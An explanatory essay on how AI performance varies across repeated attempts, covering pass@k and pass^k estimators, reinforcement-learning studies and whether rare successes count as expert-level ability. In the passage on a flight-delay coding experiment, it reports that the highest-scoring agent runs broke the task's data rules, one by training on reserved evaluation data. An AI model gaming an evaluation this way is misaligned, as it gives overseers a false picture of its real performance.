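# Peak, typical and worst-case performance in judging whether AI exceeds human experts

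## Three meanings of "better than a human expert"

Peak, typical and worst-case performance are three ways to summarize how well an AI system does a task it attempts more than once. They differ because a system given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. A claim that the system exceeds human experts can be true of its best result but false of the result a user should expect from a single try, and people who make the claim often don't say which they mean. The ambiguity also matters for regulation, because some proposed AI rules attach duties to systems that reach the level of human experts.

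### Why results vary

The variation begins with how language models produce text. A language model is a neural network that takes in a passage and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software around the network picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Each token affects the probabilities of later ones, so two answers to the same question can first differ by a single word and end up very different. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same question should always produce the same answer.

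In practice, a model can answer the same request differently even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that an open model, sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged, with 992 placing Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and the other eight in "New York City". The answers varied because a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change the model's choice between two tokens that are nearly tied. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were identical,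 though the model ran more slowly. Variation at temperature 0 is thus an engineering choice that most providers have made and that engineers can reverse. Reversing it would not make a system reliable, though, because the system may still give the same wrong answer every time it receives the same words.

These small differences can grow when a language model runs as an agent, inside a program that lets it use tools and act over many steps, for instance to search through files, edit them and run the result. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which the agent must repair a reported fault in real software. Runs of one agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different strategies. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2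 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten runs. Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the results stable, and with one model it lowered the average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, so some of the randomness had been helping the agent solve tasks.

Two runs of a web-browsing agent may also reach nearly the same overall score while solving different sets of tasks, as *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of agents that build web applications, 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs of the same model at temperature 0.

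The spread depends on the system and on how hard the task is for it. If a system succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, the leading GPT and Claude agents solved about half of the problems on which they made repeated attempts. The variance between their attempts at the same problem averaged 0.125, against 0.054 for two cheaper agents.

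Results can vary much less between runs on tasks well within a system's reach. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 computer-use tasks five times. It earned full credit all five times on 42 tasks, four times on two, and never on the other six. Models also differ in how much their results vary. *EvoWeb* (2026) tests coding agents on web applications whose requirements keep changing. Over three runs, the grade of Anthropic's Fable 5 had a standard deviation of only 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for two other Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three runs give a coarse estimate, but the gap is wide. Run-to-run variation therefore depends on the model and the task, and it tends to be greatest at the edge of what a system can do.

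### The three standards

An *attempt* is one independent run of a system on a task, or one try by a person. The *success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed. *Peak performance* is the best result among many attempts, and *typical performance* is the result to expect from a single attempt. *Worst-case performance* is the worst result over a stated set of runs, inputs or opponents. The set has to be stated because the worst result in ten ordinary runs is a much milder test than the worst in ten thousand, or the worst that a determined adversary can provoke.

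Peak, typical and worst-case performance can be far apart, as an experiment with a graded score shows. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late and asked them to improve it. They tested six pairings of an agent program with a language model and ran each pairing 52 times. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148. Among the runs that followed the task's rules, the best scored 0.7695, the median was about 0.741, and the worst improved on the starting program by only 0.0007.

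Any one of those runs alone would have been weak evidence of which pairing was better, because the standard deviation within a typical pairing (0.0107) exceeded the range of the six pairings' averages (0.0095). When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairings on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker pairing had the better average in 28 to 44 percent of the possible draws.

In the same experiment, the seven highest scores among the 312 runs all came from runs that broke the data rules. The highest score, 0.8293, came from a run that had trained its program on data reserved for evaluation, while the best legitimate run scored 0.7695. The top result out of many is the one most likely to have been obtained improperly, unless a check removes the violations first.

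Many tasks are scored only as success or failure. Suppose a system succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at a hard task, and an expert who tries once succeeds 6 times in 10. If the system can make ten attempts and keep the best, it succeeds, while the expert's single attempt fails four times in ten. If each gets only one attempt, the expert is twice as likely to succeed. The following figures treat these success rates as fixed probabilities and the attempts as independent.

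| | System | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 30% | 60% |
| At least one of ten attempts succeeds | 97% | 99.99% |
| All ten attempts succeed | 0.0006% | 0.6% |

The first entry in the middle row is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, one minus the chance that all ten attempts fail. With three attempts, the system already has a 66% chance of at least one success, compared with 60% for an expert who gets one attempt. The bottom row gives the chance of ten successes in a row, 0.3¹⁰ for the system and 0.6¹⁰ for the expert, so neither is reliable enough for someone who needs the task done properly every time.

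The system's victory depends on two conditions. First, the system gets ten attempts and the expert gets one. An expert who also had ten would win again, so the result depends partly on which human performance is the fair comparison. Second, there must be a *selector* that can recognise a successful attempt among the ten, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a person who reads all the answers. Without one, the user has ten answers and no way to tell which three are good.

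Real agents show gaps of this kind. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, built on a fairly small open model, solved 34.4% of its software tasks on an average single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. (Researchers call these measures pass@1, pass@k and pass^k.) One could truthfully describe this agent as solving over half of the benchmark or as dependable on less than a sixth of it. The choice of standard hardly matters for GPT-6 Astra on the 50 computer-use tasks, where the corresponding figures work out at about 87%, 88% and 84%.

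The gap can persist as tasks become more realistic. In *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out long office workflows across several business applications. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the average score of four models by roughly 8 percentage points, though some gained a great deal and others little. The paper concludes that a single-attempt score can fail to distinguish a consistently capable model from one that succeeds only occasionally.

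### A threshold at expert level

The choice of standard matters in practice once a law or treaty refers to human expertise. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) made a prominent proposal of this sort in March 2025. It called on governments to close the "gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to the even more capable systems known as superintelligence, and to develop controllable AI tools instead. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who works with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. He argues that the gravest danger comes from systems that combine three properties, each of which is more manageable alone.

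A system has strong *autonomy* if it can carry out tasks of many steps, or take complex actions with real-world effects, without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify, but GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, does not. A system has *generality* if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it was not specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 therefore has generality, while AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, lacks it. *Intelligence* is competence at cognitive tasks, and the test is whether a system equals a human expert at whatever it "performs best". A general system must do so in many different kinds of work, so GPT-4 fails the test, although AlphaFold passes.

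Full AGI, in Aguirre's definition, can perform essentially all human cognitive tasks "at or above top human expert level", and can also acquire new skills and apply its abilities in new domains. The essay's summary puts all three properties at levels "matching or exceeding top human capability". Aguirre stresses that no single person meets this bar, and that the nearest human equivalent would be a large group of top experts pooling their abilities. However, a table of capability levels in the essay omits the word "top" and has full AGI working "at or beyond expert level". The regulatory definition of strong intelligence also requires only the level of a human expert, so the rules would begin to apply some way below full AGI.

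The proposal sets conditions on building systems that combine the three properties, and whether a system must meet them depends on whether its autonomy, generality and intelligence all count as strong. The flat prohibition is on computing power. No system could use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, until an international agreement raised the cap. Below the cap, developers of a system strong in all three respects would be strictly liable for the harm it does, whether or not anyone proves them at fault. They would also need a national authority's approval before training it, and a safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays within authorised limits before deploying it. According to the campaign website, Keep the Future Human, such systems "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure".

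Suppose the system from the worked example is autonomous and general, and its record of three successes in ten is representative of its work across many fields. Whether it exceeds the expert then depends on how "expert level" is read. It outdoes the expert's single try if it is judged by its best of ten, and the regime applies in full to its developer. It falls short of the expert if it is judged on single attempts, and the developer could seek the exemption that Aguirre offers for "weak" AI, roughly AI below expert level at its intended tasks. Ordinary liability, which requires proof of fault, would then apply. The system would fall even further below the expert if the test were ten successes in a row.

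Aguirre never says which reading he intends. The main definition describes a system that is "able to perform" tasks, which is ambiguous because a system that solves a problem on one try in ten is able to solve it in one sense and unable in another. The phrase "performs best" in the definition of intelligence refers to the tasks a model does best, not its best attempts at a task, so it does not resolve the ambiguity. Aguirre observes in a note that a system will not always produce the same output from the same input, but he gives this as a reason why AI is hard to predict and does not connect it with the threshold.

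Aguirre gives mixed hints about which meaning he intends, but several favour dependable performance. He expects an expert-competitive system, one step below full AGI, to deliver "technical work you can count on" and to make silly mistakes only rarely. He attributes the limited autonomy of early 2025 systems partly to their lack of competence, and comments in a note on how reliable people are over tasks with many steps. He describes full AGI as able to do any computer-based job at least as well as the person who now holds it, which also sounds like a claim about everyday performance rather than the best of many tries.

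Other passages are more consistent with peak performance. As evidence of progress, Aguirre cites benchmark results such as OpenAI's o3 model scoring 88% on a test of graduate-level science, where human experts averaged 70%, but he doesn't say how many attempts the score took. He also treats a model and the software around it as a single system, such as one that generates several solutions to a mathematics problem and then checks each of them. This complicates the distinction between peak and typical performance, because a system that makes ten tries internally and has a good selector will typically achieve what the bare model achieves only at its peak.

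Aguirre asks for a probability only in his discussion of control. He writes that a guarantee that a system will stay within its limits should give the probability of something happening and a reason to believe that number. He sets no such number for capability. A regulator who wanted to apply the three-part criterion to a system that succeeds inconsistently would have to supply one, and would first need to know what each of the three standards measures, when each matters, and which one a threshold should use.

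## Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

When each attempt at a task either passes or fails, researchers measure typical performance with pass@1, peak performance with pass@k, and worst-case performance over ordinary repeated runs with pass^k (read "pass hat k"). All three depend on p, the probability that a single attempt at a given task succeeds. Pass@1 is the average of p over the tasks in a benchmark. If attempts are independent, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the average of p^k, the chance that all k succeed. The three scores are equal at k = 1. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises, so neither score means much unless k is reported with it.

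Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where an attempt counts as correct if it passes unit tests, which are short programs that check what a piece of code does. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model and the method researchers still use to estimate pass@k. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short Python problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% at least once in 100 samples. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that already has the unit tests, so the metric assumes that a correct sample will always be picked if there is one.

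Pass^k came later and met a different need. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. A language model played the customer, and the agent had to look up and change orders or bookings while following a written company policy. An attempt passed if the database ended in the one correct state and the agent had given the customer the required information. A company that receives the same request from thousands of customers needs the agent to handle all of them, and pass@k can't show whether it does because it gives full credit for one success in k attempts.

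### Estimating the metrics from a limited number of runs

An evaluator can't know p exactly, so they run the system n times on a task and estimate pass@k and pass^k from the number of successes, c. Substituting c/n for p gives biased estimates, as Chen and colleagues showed for pass@k. If the evaluator repeated the n runs many times, the average of the estimates would differ from the true value. With ten runs and three successes, the substitution gives 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 for pass@2 and 0.3² = 0.09 for pass^2.

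The unbiased method counts combinations. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. A choice contains no success only if all k runs come from the n − c failures, which can happen in C(n − c, k) ways. The share of choices with at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

A choice contains nothing but successes in C(c, k) ways, so

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

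The evaluator computes these for each task and averages over tasks. In the example, ten runs make 45 pairs. Of these, 21 contain two failures, 3 contain two successes and 21 contain one of each. Pass@2 is therefore 24/45, or 0.533, and pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.067.

These estimates are unbiased because any k of the n runs, chosen before seeing the results, have a probability of (1 − p)^k of all failing. The fraction of k-run sets in which every run fails is an average over all possible sets, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k, even though the sets overlap. The same argument applies to pass^k, with p^k as the probability that all k runs succeed.

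On average, the shortcut understates pass@k and overstates pass^k, because (1 − c/n)^k and (c/n)^k both curve upwards, so random error in c/n raises their averages. At k = 2 the average error is exactly p(1 − p)/n in each case. For a true p of 0.3 and ten runs, that is 0.021, which is small relative to a pass@2 of 0.51 but inflates a pass^2 of 0.09 by nearly a quarter.

Both formulas need at least k runs per task, and their estimates are noisy when n is close to k. At n = k, every task scores 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues took 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

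### How success is spread across tasks

Pass@1 doesn't show whether a system solves every task occasionally or a few tasks always. A system that solves each of ten tasks 30% of the time scores 30%, and so does one that always solves the same three and never solves the other seven.

| | Solves every task 30% of the time | Always solves three tasks of ten |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| pass@10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
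| pass^10 | 0.000006 | 0.30 |

Extra attempts greatly improve the first system's results but not the second's. A user could rely only on the second system, and would need to know which three tasks it can do.

These two systems mark the ends of the possible range. If pass@1 is m, then pass@k must lie between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k, and pass^k between m^k and m. A system that is equally likely to succeed on every task has the highest possible pass@k and the lowest possible pass^k for its pass@1. At k = 2, pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to twice pass@1 (in the worked example, 0.533 + 0.067 = 0.6), so if two systems have the same pass@1, the one with the higher pass@2 must have the lower pass^2.

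Real systems fall between the extremes. On τ-bench's retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of the time on a single attempt. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed eight times in a row on only 2% of them. Yao and colleagues measured a little under 25%. That is poor for a customer-service agent, but the difference from 2% means that GPT-4o's successes were concentrated on tasks it nearly always passed.

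The same comparison is possible for the software agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran 60,000 times, using three models, each in two agent programs and at two temperature settings. The table compares the measured figures for two of these agents with those that perfectly even success would produce. The two are DeepSWE, whose scores appeared in the first section, and Devstral-2, a larger open model from the French company Mistral.

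| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@5 if success were even | pass^5 | pass^5 if success were even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 49.1% | 10% |

DeepSWE solved 34.4% of the benchmark on average with one attempt and 53% with five. Applying the formula for a single task to the 34.4% average would predict 88% with five attempts. The formula is correct for each task, but applying it to an average assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the system. For the same reason, the 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, from the worked example in the first section, applies only to a single task and not to a benchmark on which the system averages 30%.

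The gap between pass^5 and pass@5 is about 37 points for DeepSWE and 27 for Devstral-2. In their introduction, Bjarnason and colleagues give 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but their detailed results show that this is the largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5. Devstral-2 had this rise in the other agent program, where its pass@1 was about 35% and its pass@5 about 60%. That pass@5 was slightly lower than the model's pass@1 in the program that suited it better.

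Some benchmarks report a ratio to separate consistency from average level. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench's successor to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1. A system that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the others would score 1, while one that solves each task in 30% of attempts would score 0.09. The ratio still depends partly on average level. A system that solves each task in 90% of attempts would score 0.81, although its successes are spread just as evenly across tasks as those of the 30% system.

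### How pass@k grows with more attempts

On a single task, each further attempt multiplies the remaining chance of failure by 1 − p, so pass@k rises quickly unless p is tiny. A benchmark's pass@k rises more slowly because it averages over tasks with very different values of p. Chen and colleagues print three of their Python problems, which Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. Ten samples give an 84% chance of solving the second, but a hundred give only a 39% chance of solving the third. Once the easy tasks are almost certain to be solved, further gains come from tasks with smaller and smaller p.

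The best settings also change with k. For one of the smaller Codex models, pass@1 was highest at a temperature of 0.2 and pass@100 at 0.8. More random sampling produces more varied attempts, and pass@k does not penalize the bad ones. A developer who publishes the best figure for each metric may therefore be describing two differently configured systems.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to repeated sampling, which uses more computing power to give a model more attempts at each task and so improve its results. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found limits to this in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*. They gave several 7-billion-parameter models 640 attempts at each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and found that further sampling rarely solved anything new once the number of attempts was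 large. In theory pass@k approaches 100% as k grows if every task has some chance of success, however small, but a one-in-a-million chance is of little practical use to someone who can make only a thousand attempts.

Retries also add less when a model's attempts are already consistent. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that, on software-repair tasks from the SWE-bench family, a second attempt raised the share solved by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 56.5% to 60.0%, and by its open model GPT-OSS 120B from 43.6% to 51.1%. The rise from pass@1 to pass@2 equals the average over tasks of p(1 − p), the run-to-run variance described in the first section. A gain of only 3.5 points therefore means that, on most tasks, GPT-5.2 either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

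### When rankings reverse

Two systems' pass@k curves can cross because they depend on how successes are spread across tasks. For example, one system might have a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while another always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, the second system leads by 25% to 10%. With three attempts, the first leads by 27% to 25%, and its lead keeps growing as attempts are added.

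Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this common training method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes successful lines of reasoning more probable. Developers credit it with much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. Yue and colleagues asked whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. They reasoned that a model with new abilities should solve more problems than its base model, the version without this training, even when both get many attempts.

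Yue and colleagues compared models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six mathematics benchmarks, and ran further tests on programming and on problems with images. The trained versions and the base models ran at the same temperature with the same prompts, and the base models received no worked examples. The trained versions scored higher on every benchmark at k = 1, but the base models had overtaken them on every benchmark by the time k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of scientific and mathematical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 declined.

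The success rates on individual problems explain how both could happen. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, and more had a rate of zero. Training had made the model less like the system that solves every task occasionally and more like the one that always solves some tasks and never solves the others. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning of the trained models "remains bounded by that of the base model". By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions scored above its base at every k.

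The replies dispute what the crossing means more than whether it occurs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) summarises an argument by Wen and colleagues that the crossing results from counting right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and that it should disappear if an attempt passes only when the reasoning is right too. Yue and colleagues had found that the AIME problems a trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve. Deng and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning failed to raise pass@k, but in their tests training made some problems solvable and others unsolvable, which undercuts the idea of a fixed boundary.

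*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base versions up to k = 16. This is weak evidence against a reversal, since most of the crossings Yue and colleagues reported occurred at values of k above 16.

In a more careful measurement from July 2026, Zhou (*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model three times from different random starting points and tested each version with 256 attempts per problem. The table gives the average share of problems solved on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

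| Attempts | Base model | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After Zhou's modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

The reversal in the second and third columns appears only at 256 attempts and amounts to 0.8 points, about as much as the three training runs differed from one another. There was no reversal on MATH500, an easier set.

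The overall change was small, but ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 39 points on problems that the base model solved on fewer than 10% of attempts but had a fair chance of solving at least once in 256. Zhou attributes this drop to how rarely training produces a correct solution to such problems. Training uses groups of eight attempts, and if p is 1%, about 92% of groups contain no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make the model's output less varied, so the rare correct solution can disappear before training has rewarded it. If the base model failed a problem on all eight attempts, the modified method does not use that problem to teach new behaviour, but keeps the model's answers to it close to what they were.

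The model given the modified training outperformed the base model at every number of attempts, so the reversal is a side effect of how developers usually run this training and is not inevitable. Zhou tested one small model on two mathematics benchmarks, and the effect may be larger or smaller in the largest current systems. But a developer who trains for success on the first attempt can weaken a system's best result over hundreds of attempts without noticing, because the headline score goes up.

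Other researchers now train models to raise pass@k. In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models on several rewordings of each question to keep their solutions varied. They reported average pass@32 gains of 4.97% and 4.35% for two small Qwen3 models.

### Guessing and noise

Guessing can raise pass@k when k is large. Dragoi and colleagues tested models on a set of probability problems that had only 30 distinct answers. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model reached a pass@k of 100%. Blind guessing could produce the same result, since 128 random picks from 30 equally likely answers would include the right one 98.7% of the time. AIME answers are harder to guess because they can be any whole number from 0 to 999, but 640 blind guesses per problem would still include the right answer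 for 47% of the problems.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 problems on fewer than 5% of its attempts, and it reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. The trained model did so on 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model reasoned validly at least once on five of six such problems, leaving out one ambiguous case. The counts are small, but they show that guessing alone did not produce the reversal. Yue and colleagues also point out that a program is very unlikely to pass every unit test by chance, and their programming results followed the same pattern.

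But luck also plays some part in programming. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,815 runs on 47 software-repair tasks and judged that 10.7% of the successful runs had reached a correct repair through a weak process. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models.

A small k limits how much lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) still uses pass@k to measure whether training has expanded a model's abilities, on the ground that it tests whether the model can produce a correct line of reasoning at all. It stops at k = 8 to save computation. Eight blind guesses at an AIME problem would include the correct answer less than 1% of the time.

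Dragoi and colleagues propose to set a minimum success rate instead. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of tasks on which at least a fraction τ of attempts succeed. With τ at 0.8, a task counts only if the system solves it four times in five. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ.

The factor in front of Cover@τ is the weight. At k = 1 it is the same for every τ, which gives pass@1. As k grows, the weight concentrates near zero, and at k = 100 more than 99% of it falls on success rates below 5%. A high pass@100 therefore mostly indicates that the system's success rates are above zero. By the same reasoning, pass^k has weights kτ^(k−1), which concentrate near 1 as k grows.

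The choice of τ can change which model ranks first. In one test on integration problems, Dragoi and colleagues compared a base model with five versions of it trained with different kinds of reinforcement learning. The version trained with GRPO, a standard method, had the best pass@1 (59.7%) and solved the largest share of problems at least 20% of the time (66.0%). But it solved only 48.7% of them at least 80% of the time, compared with about 56% for two of the other models. Cover@τ makes the required reliability explicit, but somebody has to choose it, and a problem that a model solves 79% of the time adds nothing to the score when τ is 0.8.

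The other complaint about pass@k is statistical. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue that it ranks models unstably when attempts are few and has no simple formula for its uncertainty. They propose replacing it with a Bayesian estimate of the success rate, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any attempts. After c successes in n attempts at a question, the estimate is (c + 1)/(n + 2), so three successes in ten give 0.333 instead of 0.3. The model's score is the average of these estimates over all questions, and a further formula gives the range in which the true value probably lies. If two models' ranges overlap, Hariri and colleagues recommend declaring no winner.

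With this starting assumption, the Bayesian score always ranks models in the same order as pass@1 and adds an error estimate. Hariri and colleagues gave eleven models 80 attempts at each question of several mathematics competitions and measured how many attempts it took for the ranking to settle into its final order. For one competition, the ranking settled after an average of 44.2 attempts with the Bayesian score and 69.5 with pass@k. For another, it settled after 27.1 and 48.5 attempts, respectively.

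This comparison favours the Bayesian score by design, because the "final order" was the order by average accuracy over all 80 attempts. It shows that pass@k is a slow way to find out which model has the better pass@1, but not that pass@k measures peak performance badly. Where two models' curves cross, a measure of peak performance ought to rank them differently from average accuracy. The call for error estimates applies whichever metric is used. In a simulation by Hariri and colleagues with 30 questions, two systems had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 attempts per question, the better one came out ahead only 84% of the time, and it took 199 attempts to raise that to about 95%.

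Bjarnason and colleagues calculate from the variation in their own runs that detecting a true difference of two percentage points between software agents takes about nine full runs of the benchmark per agent, and that detecting a difference of one point takes 36. They found that most papers report pass@1 from a single run. They recommend running the benchmark several times and reporting pass@k and pass^k alongside the average.

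## When a rare success counts as an ability

The case for judging an AI system by its best result rests on a short argument about what it means to be able to do something:

1. In one of k attempts, the system produced a result better than human experts produce.
2. Whatever a system can produce in k attempts, it is able to do.
3. Therefore the system is able to beat human experts.

The first line is true if the result is genuine, and the conclusion follows from the two premises. The weak point is line 2, the ability premise. It matters a great deal for a proposal like Aguirre's, which defines AGI by what a system is "able to perform". If the premise is true, a system with a high pass@k on expert-level tasks meets that definition however low its pass@1 is.

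### A lucky dart and a random typist

The philosopher Anthony Kenny gave the best-known counterexample in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975). A hopeless darts player may hit the bull's-eye once in his life but be unable to do it again when asked. Kenny concludes that the player never had the ability, even though it was evidently possible for him to hit it. If Kenny is right, doing something once does not prove the ability to do it, and the ability premise fails even when k is 1.

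Not all philosophers agree with Kenny. Mandelkern, a philosopher at New York University, describes two natural thoughts that conflict when someone hits a bull's-eye by fluke. One is that people are able to do only what is under their control. The other is that doing something shows that one is able to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) reports a distinction by Alfred Mele that would let both thoughts be true. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it in a "simple" sense, but had no "intentional" ability to do so, because that requires some control over the outcome. Mandelkern disputes that "able" has this second sense in ordinary language.

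The argument for peak performance is either trivial or unproven, depending on which of Mele's two senses of "able" it uses. If it uses the simple sense, the ability premise is true, but the conclusion only repeats that the system beat the experts once. The intentional sense would make the conclusion worth knowing, but one success in k attempts doesn't establish it.

A program that picks characters at random from 50 symbols has about one chance in 10¹⁶⁹⁹ of typing a particular proof 1,000 characters long. Because that chance is above zero, the ability premise with no limit on k, the number of attempts, would imply that the program can prove every theorem that has a proof of that length. To avoid this, a defender of the premise has to restrict k to a number of attempts that someone could feasibly make. That limit excludes the random typist, but a darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in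 a hundred throws would still count as able to hit it.

However, both comparisons are unfair to AI systems in one respect. On a standard dartboard, the inner bull is 12.7 mm across and the scoring area is 340 mm, so darts landing at random in the scoring area would hit the inner bull about once in 700 throws. A player who hits it once in a hundred throws is bad at darts but does better than chance. A model that writes a correct proof once in a hundred attempts is much further from chance, since random typing would practically never produce one. Its rare successes show that it has some ability, but they give no assurance that its next attempt will succeed.

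A single success is also weak evidence of how soon to expect another. If a system succeeds once in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.25% to 44.5%. The next success would take, on average, hundreds of attempts at the lowest rate and two or three at the highest.

### Ability as a success rate

If a single success or failure is too little evidence to settle whether a person or system has an ability, a natural alternative is to look at how often they succeed. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, defends the "success view", on which having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of possible situations. She contrasts it with "possibilism", on which having an ability means only that a certain kind of success is possible. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of the success view, a person has the ability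 to do something if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to.

The success view handles single attempts sensibly. A good golfer who misses an easy putt still has the ability to sink it, and Kenny's darts player doesn't gain an ability from his one hit, because a single attempt barely changes the overall proportion of successes. But applying the view to an AI system requires two further inputs.

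Jaster holds that any adequate theory of ability must allow for abilities that come in degrees and for standards that vary with context. The success rate that counts as high enough may therefore differ between tasks. A batter who gets a hit three times in ten is among the best in baseball, while a pilot who landed safely three times in ten would not be called able to land a plane. Similarly, the system in the first section's worked example, which succeeds 30% of the time, could count as able to do a task in one setting and unable in another.

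Whether a success counts as an ability also depends on which situations are relevant. A model may solve a problem nearly every time with one wording of the request and never with another. Simon Kittle, also cited in the encyclopedia, calls an ability "global" if the agent can exercise it in a wide range of circumstances and "local" if only in a narrow range. Both are real abilities, so an evaluator who reports a success rate should also report the wording, tools and other conditions under which it holds.

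Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin apply this literature to AI in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, they propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The paper mainly aims to make that condition precise for language models, for which "trying" has no obvious meaning. Their proposal explains why evaluators don't hold a failure against a model when the request was badly worded, since the model was then not trying to do that task. It also counts against the ability premise, because a model that succeeds once in 500 proper attempts does not reliably succeed. However, as with "sufficient proportion", someone still has to choose the success rate that counts as "reliably".

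Barbara Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* describes abilities as stable features of ourselves that we can rely on in many situations, and notes that we need to know them in order to plan. Someone who can't ride a bicycle, for example, doesn't consider cycling to work. This role in planning supports requiring some reliability before counting a success as an ability, because a manager who knows only that a system once succeeded at a task can't plan around it.

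People often get credit for rare successes. A mathematician who proves a theorem on the twenty-first attempt was able to prove it, and nobody averages in the twenty failures. But mathematicians normally notice when an approach has failed, discard it, and share only a proof they have checked. Models are less good at filtering their own attempts this way when feedback is unclear.

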